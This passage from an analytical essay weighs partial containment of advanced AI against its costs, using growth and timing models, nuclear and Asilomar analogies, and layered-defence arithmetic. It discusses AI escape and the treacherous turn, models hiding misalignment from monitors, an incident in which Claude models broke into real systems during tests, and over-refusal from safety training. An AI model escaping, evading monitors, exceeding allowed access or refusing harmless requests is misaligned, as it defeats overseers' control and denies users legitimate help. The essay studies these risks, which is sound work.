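Jones's first model can also be used to judge a container that reduces both growth and risk. If the container halves both, g/δ stays the same, and people should accept the same total risk to reach the same income. If it halves growth but cuts risk by three quarters, g/δ doubles. With γ at 2, it is then worth letting consumption triple at a total risk of about 5%, instead of stopping at a 57% increase and a 4% risk. So a container that slows growth can still make people richer in the end, because the lower risk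 justifies using the AI for longer. This calculation ignores what people lose by waiting, since the model treats all the growth as arriving at once.

Jones acknowledges that the models leave out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the analysis to pauses. After a correction to the computer code in August 2025, the best choice in some cases was to pause rather than use AI immediately. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations, so they would accept less risk.

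### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems, and finds that each second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. The opportunity might last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would waste only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction would waste all of it. By this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

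In a simplified case where humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would use up 1% of that time, and a one-year delay would use up a billionth. Waiting another year would therefore be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. This reasoning supports a delay but not a permanent halt. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Sealing superintelligence forever might be such a catastrophe if nothing else could take its place.

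Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and successful AI would raise this to 1,400, then launching it immediately increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

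The 1,400-year figure comes from assuming that people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If remaining life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. People may also be unwilling to risk their current lives even for a very long one. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

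People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while the danger of launching falls at a steady rate. The best time to launch is when another year's reduction in danger no longer makes up for the deaths. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Chance of disaster if launched now | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
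|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

For example, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years. By then the danger has dropped to about 19%, but about 21% of the people alive at the start have died. By the reasoning of the 2003 paper, people should wait much longer, because the lives at stake include everyone who might ever be born.

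After adding more detail, Bostrom arrives at a plan that includes some containment. He suggests developing AI quickly and then pausing before full use, often for a few months or years, because researchers would learn most about safety by studying the finished system in restricted conditions. The container would only need to hold for the length of the pause. The plan depends on the pause reducing the danger quickly, and it would fail if the system escaped during the study.

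Waiting for superintelligence would lose fewer lives if medicine improved without it. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lose no more lives than waiting less than ten does now. Specialised medical AI could help bring this about, but Bostrom doubts that it would happen soon, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world.

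Bostrom also warns that a short pause could become permanent. Each time the launch date came, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were neither old nor ill. Competition makes this unlikely when several developers are close to success, but a single international authority would face no such pressure. Enforcing a pause on every developer therefore makes it more likely that the delay becomes a permanent loss.

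In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving future generations out of the calculation. He reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom cautions in the paper's online edition that finding the best timing all things considered would require considering other important factors that the paper does not cover. The two Bostrom papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. Neither calculation settles how someone who values both present and future people should weigh them against each other.

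### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the bacteria might spread a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume.

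The conference's published statement, by Berg and four colleagues, matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions, while the most dangerous experiments were to be postponed. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed rules, with four levels of laboratory security. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

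The rules slowed some researchers. In *Invisible Frontiers*, a history of the race to make human insulin in bacteria, Stephen Hall describes how a Harvard team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. A rival group working with the company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. The group succeeded in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982. By then the authorities had relaxed many of the rules because the worst fears had not come true.

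Containment therefore delayed parts of genetic engineering without stopping the field. The researchers had an advantage that overseers of a superintelligence might lack, because bacteria can't recognise a safety test or behave well until the rules are relaxed. Each year without an accident was thus good evidence that the work was safe. Containment also left the bacteria almost as useful, since a scientist could study a gene or collect insulin without releasing them alive. Graded rules are likely to work best for AI where people can test a system's hazards in the same way and get what they want from it while it stays contained.

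### Nuclear power

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and then slowed sharply in many countries. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. People who fear that safety rules will stifle AI often cite this history, but researchers disagree about how much of the slowdown the rules caused.

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that ever-stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, after inflation. Regulators often changed requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on loans. A 2020 study in *Joule* by Eash-Gates and colleagues found more mixed causes. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell that keeps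 radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulations explained only part of that increase.

Demand for new plants also weakened because electricity use grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. Many of the cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules. France, meanwhile, kept building reactors and came to get most of its electricity from them.

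The nuclear slowdown did not make the American economy stagnate, because utilities could burn coal and gas instead. But it did harm people's health, since coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting nuclear accidents. Peter Lang estimated in the journal *Energies* in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if its early growth and falling costs had continued. That is a generous assumption, because few technologies keep up their early pace for half a century. But even a much smaller number of deaths would be a serious loss, and it would barely show up in growth figures.

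## Partial containment and how much risk it leaves

Defenders of partial containment would judge an AI's container the way people judge nuclear reactors, by how much risk it leaves and how much use it allows. No regulator requires proof that a reactor can never fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. A reactor that meets this standard could still have an accident, but it supplies electricity for decades.

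### Light, medium and heavy containment

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the developer. A light measure, such as putting the off switch within easy reach, is about as much of a burden as adding a software library. A medium measure noticeably reduces the system's performance or makes it harder to develop. A heavy measure severely limits what developers can do with the system, for instance by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions.

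Earlier researchers had worked mainly on heavy measures, which may allow theoretical guarantees. Babcock and colleagues thought these too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. A weaker container can prevent more disasters if enough developers use it. Suppose one developer in ten would use a heavy container that prevents 99% of disasters, while eight in ten would use a medium one that prevents 70%. If all developers are equally likely to cause a disaster, the heavy container would prevent about 10% of all disasters and the medium one 56%.

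The amount of containment needed depends on the system. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought the AI research of the time needed no more than light measures, but they doubted these would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

The three grades measure cost, which is only loosely related to how well containment works. An air gap is expensive but doesn't protect a system's logs. Telling a model the rules of its sandbox costs almost nothing and can make the model much less likely to reach outside it.

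### Layers borrowed from a nuclear plant

Developers can also combine several imperfect measures, which security engineers call defence in depth. In Babcock and colleagues' design, an AI must break through an inner barrier before it can start on the next. This gives monitoring software time to notice the attempt and developers time to shut the system down. But an answer that persuades an operator to release the AI gets past all the barriers at once. Babcock and colleagues therefore consider the output channels especially important to defend.

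Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, models AI containment on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant, with four levels of defence:

| Level | In a nuclear plant | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Low-enriched fuel that cannot explode like a bomb | Goals and architecture that make the system halt when something goes wrong |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Limits on self-improvement, and monitors that stop the system if it turns against its owners |
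| Barriers | A concrete containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has already escaped |

Turchin relies most on the second level. Bostrom calls the moment when an AI turns against its owners the "treacherous turn". Turchin argues that an AI can't start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to, so a monitor might catch the decision. The opportunity could last only a millisecond, so Turchin recommends designs that make it longer and keep the system's reasoning readable. This works only if the AI decides at a definite moment and in a form the monitor can read. A system that had gradually learned to deceive during training might never have such a moment.

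By the time an AI tests the barriers, the first two levels have already failed. Turchin gives the barriers only about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI at that point. The outside measures are even more speculative and include starting a second AI to stop the first. An escaped AI could grow stronger as it gained resources, unlike radioactive contamination, which weakens with distance and time. Turchin concludes that the whole system has a fairly good chance of containing an AI of roughly human ability but probably could not hold a superintelligence. He therefore sees its main purpose as stopping the contained AI from becoming one.

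### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a container has three layers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Even poor measures can add up to a good defence. Turchin calculates that if 30 independent measures each fail 90% of the time, they all fail together only about 4% of the time.

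If there is also a 1% chance of a single cause that defeats all three layers, such as an administrator mistakenly turning them off, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of that. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would lower the total only to about 1.01%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%. Overseers who already have several layers can therefore gain more by looking for what the layers have in common than by adding another.

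Turchin's 30 measures also offer less protection if they share weaknesses. If they fall into five groups, and the measures in each group always fail together, the chance that all 30 fail rises from 4% to 59%.

In 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded almost all of its backup generators. Having many generators made little difference because the same wave reached most of them.

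Layers around AI systems have failed together too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet while they were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions also described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, which gave them less reason for caution.

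A layer can also be missing without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. If overseers think they have three layers that each fail one time in ten but actually have two, the risk is ten times what they believe.

### When the layers face an opponent

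Turchin reports that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying probabilities in this way, because whether an agent passes each stage depends on how capable it is. A sufficiently capable agent may pass them all or find a way around them.

The effect can be large even if the layers share no parts. Suppose developers don't know how capable their system is. There is a 90% chance that it is ordinary and each layer fails 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it is exceptional and each layer fails 55% of the time. On average, each layer still fails 10% of the time. But the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 1.7%, which is 17 times the figure for independent layers. Once two layers have failed, the system is probably exceptional, and the third layer has about an even chance of failing too.

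An opponent can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and nobody notices the failures, the system will eventually get out. If overseers notice half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the system down after the first one they notice, its chance of ever escaping is only about 0.2%. A monitor that catches half of the attempts can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only if somebody acts on its warnings, which OpenAI's team failed to do in May 2026.

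Developers can more easily measure how often each layer fails than how often all the layers fail together. If a layer stops 29 test attacks in a row, developers can be 95% confident that it fails against fewer than one in ten attacks of that kind. Confirming a combined failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tests of the whole container without a failure.

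### A small risk repeated for a century

Yampolskiy's main objection to partial containment is that safety has to last. In an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, analyzed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

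Yampolskiy is right that small risks accumulate. If a container has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over a thousand years it is about 63%. But the comparison with perpetual motion goes too far, because no law of physics forbids a century without a catastrophe. A layered container can also survive many bugs, provided that they don't together open a way through every layer.

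This calculation assumes that the risk never changes. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's argument with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to develop countermeasures as AI advances. For example, LeCun predicts that a personal AI assistant at least as intelligent as an attacking AI will block attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Koçak and colleagues find that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about the future, including how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

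The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on whether the yearly risk rises or falls:

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Stays the same | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every ten years | 1.4% | 35% | More than 99.9% |

If the yearly risk keeps halving, the total risk never rises much above 1.5%, however long people use the technology. Imperfect containment can therefore provide permanent safety, but only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

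### What would make the risk fall

People can reduce the risk by learning from failures that are small enough to survive. The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by more than 95% since the 1970s, partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. AI developers can study break-outs in the same way, but AI, unlike aircraft, becomes more capable while investigators are working, so lessons from one generation reduce the risk only if they still apply to the next.

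Developers could also limit an AI's capability to what their containment can handle. Turchin compares this to running a reactor at a steady power instead of letting the chain reaction grow. He suggests that an AI able to do the work of about ten people might be useful and still controllable, while one equivalent to more than a thousand could break most of the proposed defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive guess. Any such limit would have to hold despite competition that pushes developers to build more capable systems.

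A third possibility is to use the most capable systems less often. If each use carries a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% over 1,000 uses, but only about one in 22,000 over 100,000 uses. Turchin therefore suggests asking an advanced AI once for a specialised program, perhaps one that searches for new drugs, then using only that program. But people would have to check the program, and a commercial model answers far more than 100,000 requests a day. Turchin also expects any containment system to fail eventually if millions of AIs run for many years.

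The container might also be temporary, as Babcock and colleagues hope. If researchers learned to align advanced AI after 15 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% would add up to about 1.5% over that time. The container would then not need to last a century, though people would need good evidence that the alignment methods worked before removing it.

A better container can also lead people to take more risks. Turchin warns that owners who trust their container may run more dangerous experiments. If the container cuts the chance of catastrophe in each experiment to a tenth, but they run ten times as many, the expected number of catastrophes stays the same.

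### How much risk anyone may accept

Even a steady 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction would be high by the standards of other industries. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggested limiting the risk of death that an industry imposes on any member of the public to one in 10,000 a year, and the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people to one in 5,000 a year. A 0.1% risk would be ten times the first limit and five times the second, even though the second is for a vastly smaller disaster than extinction.

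Refusing all risk would also cause deaths if advanced AI would otherwise have cured fatal diseases. Jones's models include this trade-off, but only for a society that is choosing for itself. A company that runs a dangerous AI exposes billions of people who never agreed to the risk and may see little of the profit.

That is a reason for governments to set the limit, as they do for nuclear power. But most of the people an escaped AI could harm would have no vote in any one country's decision, even a democratic one. The limit would also have to cover all developers together. If ten companies each caused a 0.1% yearly risk and considered it negligible, everyone would face a risk of about 1% a year.

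At present, nobody could check whether a company had met such a limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks we can't easily put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for a period of months. Past years without a catastrophe don't provide one either, since it would take about 3,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1%.

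### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies already practise partial containment without such a measurement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, especially in cybersecurity. If a user asked about restricted topics, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

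The arrangement continued with later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Like the laboratory rules that followed Asilomar, the arrangement is stricter where the estimated danger is greater, though Anthropic also considers who the user is.

Graded access mainly prevents people from misusing the model. It would do much less to stop a model that pursued its own aims on Anthropic's computers. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the safeguards would also offer little protection if someone stole its weights and ran them elsewhere.

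The safeguards also provide some evidence about whether competitive companies will adopt burdensome measures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to critics in which Dario Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei has an interest in making the company look willing to make sacrifices. Still, Anthropic adopted safeguards that blocked some legitimate customers, which is more than a light measure in Babcock and colleagues' sense.

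Anthropic later relaxed some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company reduced its biology blocks in August to cut false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. It was more cautious in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Fable 5.1 that September, says that the cybersecurity safeguards would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses while the company improved its classifiers, though all users may search source code for security flaws. Competition therefore hasn't prevented Anthropic from using safeguards that block some harmless work, but the company has strong reasons to block less of it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much protection it gives up when it does.

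### Low risk because of limited abilities

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. METR reviewed this assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

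The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

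METR had reached a similar view in the spring about a different risk, that a model might automate research and development. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, because other evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such work in key fields. But it found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

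Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm. These three judgments are not independent, because a model that was good at acting covertly could hide its misalignment during testing and then evade the monitoring meant to stop it. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.

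Limited capability also provides protection, but developers are working to make models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI research and development inside Anthropic has become about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as three times.

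If the models' limited abilities stop providing protection, safeguards will have to provide more. Researchers are therefore studying how people and other AI systems can oversee a model that its developers do not trust, so that it can still do useful work.

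## Whether safer systems have to be less useful

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described how developers might use a strong model they don't trust. A weaker model that they do trust scores how suspicious each output looks, and people check the highest-scoring ones. If the strong model produces 100,000 outputs a day and staff can read 1,000, only the weaker model checks the other 99,000. The method uses computing power and staff time, and every false alarm delays useful work.

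These losses are a safety cost, meaning the usefulness, speed or money lost by making a system safer. Researchers often call it the alignment tax or safety tax. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define it as unavoidable in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, where they write that training a model on safety examples "will inevitably sacrifice" some general performance. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable.

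People who think developers can pursue control and capability together may mean that safety work makes systems only slightly less useful, that it makes them more useful, or that some designs need less containment to begin with. Experiments on present models can test the first two claims, but the third still rests mostly on argument.

### A small model that people preferred

The best-known evidence that safety work can make a system more useful dates from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a child by writing more requests of the same kind. OpenAI hired people to write and rank good answers, then trained new models on their work. People who compared the results preferred one of the new models, with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

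This form of alignment helped users more than making the model a hundred times larger. But the trained models did worse on some standard tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

This training mainly benefited the person making the request. A model that refuses to help design a weapon protects other people, but it is simply less useful to the user who wanted the design. Safety work is therefore most likely to make a system more useful when users themselves want the safety property, such as an agent admitting it hasn't finished a task.

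### What safety training takes away

More recent experiments have studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning, while DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 test questions.

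| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model both more capable and more dangerous. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at these tests than it had been before the reasoning training.

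Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from training the model on examples written by other models or people, which also pushed it towards an unfamiliar style. Xie and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters rephrase each example in its own words before training on it. Training on the original examples lowered the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the set. With the rephrased examples, accuracy fell to between 42.3% and 48.7%, still a loss of at least nine percentage points, and average safety scores stayed above 96%. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that earlier remedies reduced the loss without quite eliminating it.

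Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training method instead. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Let s be the direction that most improves safety and r the direction that most improves reasoning. If their dot product s·r is negative, a step along s makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This removes the part of s that points opposite to r and keeps the rest. For example, if s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 2), then s′ is (3, 0). Sun and colleagues prove that the safety steps then do no direct harm to reasoning, apart from a remainder that shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller.

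In one paper's test of a 7-billion-parameter model, safety training raised the average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average for mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely fell, from 65.50% to 64.82%. But the same model appears, based on matching safety scores elsewhere in the paper, to have refused 47.67% of harmless requests in three tests, up from 4.67% before the training. The requests in these tests look harmful, so the model would presumably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. Extra training on harmless requests cut the refusals to 22.33%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from about 99% to 96%.

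So the safer system was much less useful to users, mostly because it refused more requests, and a mathematics test doesn't measure refusals. A developer who reported only the reasoning scores could wrongly conclude that safety had barely reduced the system's usefulness.

Restricting a system's tools can also make it less useful. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) found that narrower tool access in a fully simulated payments workflow cut the average catastrophic failure rate from 4.48% to 0.60%, but lowered task success from 84.51% to 60.06%.

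### Showing a model good examples early

Safety training usually comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up such behaviour from the text they are trained on.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the material about AI in their training text. For one model, about 1% of that text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other misaligned aim. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9%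 for the model trained on the extra documents. On questions that the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most of the text about AI helped less, lowering the 45% to 31%.

The benefit lasted through later training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The other model's average score on seven capability tests was two to four percentage points lower, depending on when the documents were added. Tice and colleagues call this difference minimal, though four points is about 8% of the ordinary model's score of 49%. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to find out how much of the difference was chance.

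This is good evidence that one kind of safety work can be done with little loss of usefulness, but the test only measured which of two written options a model picked. The models were too weak to work as agents, so we can't infer much from the result about what a capable system would do with real tools and a long task.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, meaning one with no goals to pursue in the world. One part develops theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The system should report its uncertainty, and it should not try to please anyone or make its predictions come true.

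Suppose someone asks a system whether an action is dangerous. The system assigns a 99% probability to a theory on which the action is harmless, and 1% to a theory on which it causes a disaster half the time. The system should report a 0.5% chance of disaster. If it relied only on the most likely theory, it would report no danger.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for research and as a guardrail for other AIs. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit, perhaps 0.1%.

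An oracle is restricted in how it can act, but it may still have aims and shape its answers to serve them. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such aims, so it would have no reason to manipulate its readers or escape. If developers could build such a system, they could worry less about containing it. They would still have to make sure that training had not produced hidden goals. A truthful answer could also help somebody build a weapon.

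The main objection is that people want AI to do things, and it is easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A company could write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action that would most increase the company's profits, then takes that action. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the predictor had none. Scientist AI could be used as a guard on agents, but it would then have to predict the effects of plans that a very capable agent may have designed to look harmless.

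### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out a framework for "guaranteed safe" AI in 2024. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below a set limit.

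Controlling an electricity grid is a promising use. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines and the range of possible demand, and the specification would require that no line carry more than its capacity. An AI could design a new control program by any method, however obscure, because operators would install it only if the verifier accepted its proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this approach with a £59 million programme.

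Because the verifier is sound, it must reject any program that lacks a proof it can check, even if the program is safe. The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as the world model it depends on. Engineers can predict when a power line will overheat, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how people will respond to a change in tax law.

Supporters can reply that many valuable tasks are more like the grid than the tax law. In those cases, a certified control program could run with little further containment, and its operators would keep most of the benefit. The AI that designed the program would still need a container, since the proof covers only the program.

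### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman's alternative is to limit what superintelligence is for. In a November 2025 Microsoft AI essay on "humanist superintelligence," he proposed systems that exceed human ability at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or developing clean energy, while remaining under human control. He rejected the pursuit of an unlimited system that acts with a high degree of autonomy.

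Medicine is Suleyman's most developed example. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of 304 difficult published cases. Doctors solved about 20%, though they were at a disadvantage because they had no access to colleagues, reference books or search tools. The result still suggests that an AI could be extremely useful in one field without being free to act in every field.

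However, the specialised diagnostic system got its answers by coordinating general-purpose language models, including one from OpenAI. If superhuman medicine depends on a general model, somebody still has to contain or align that model.

The broader objection is that "humanist" describes the result Suleyman wants more than a way to achieve it. A system that can plan a course of treatment has abilities that would also be useful outside medicine, and the essay gives no technical method for keeping it to medicine. Suleyman treats containment as a prerequisite, so his proposal can't replace it. A company that accepted these limits would also have to compete with companies that didn't.

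### Limiting permissions instead of intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would let developers keep making systems more intelligent but restrict what the systems may do and know. Luuk expresses an AI's competence, meaning its ability to affect the world, as

competence = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, the range of actions open to the system. Each runs from 0 to 1. The term IKC covers new discoveries that the system can put to use, and KC covers methods that somebody already knows. The final C covers the effects of authority alone, since even a fool can do great damage with the right button.

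If all three quantities start at 0.5, competence is 0.875. Halving intelligence lowers competence to about 0.81, while halving control lowers it to about 0.44. With no control, competence is zero, however intelligent the system is.

The equation illustrates Luuk's view but can't prove it, because Luuk chose a form in which control multiplies everything else. It also treats the three quantities as separate, although an intelligent system might gain control by finding a security flaw or persuading an employee. Luuk accepts this but argues that well-designed barriers would slow it down. For example, persuading one employee isn't enough if a dangerous action needs approval from more than one person.

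Luuk also argues that a superintelligence would have to test its ideas to develop a new physical technology, and that intelligence can't make a slow experiment finish sooner. In Luuk's simulation, agents discover new capabilities by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r.

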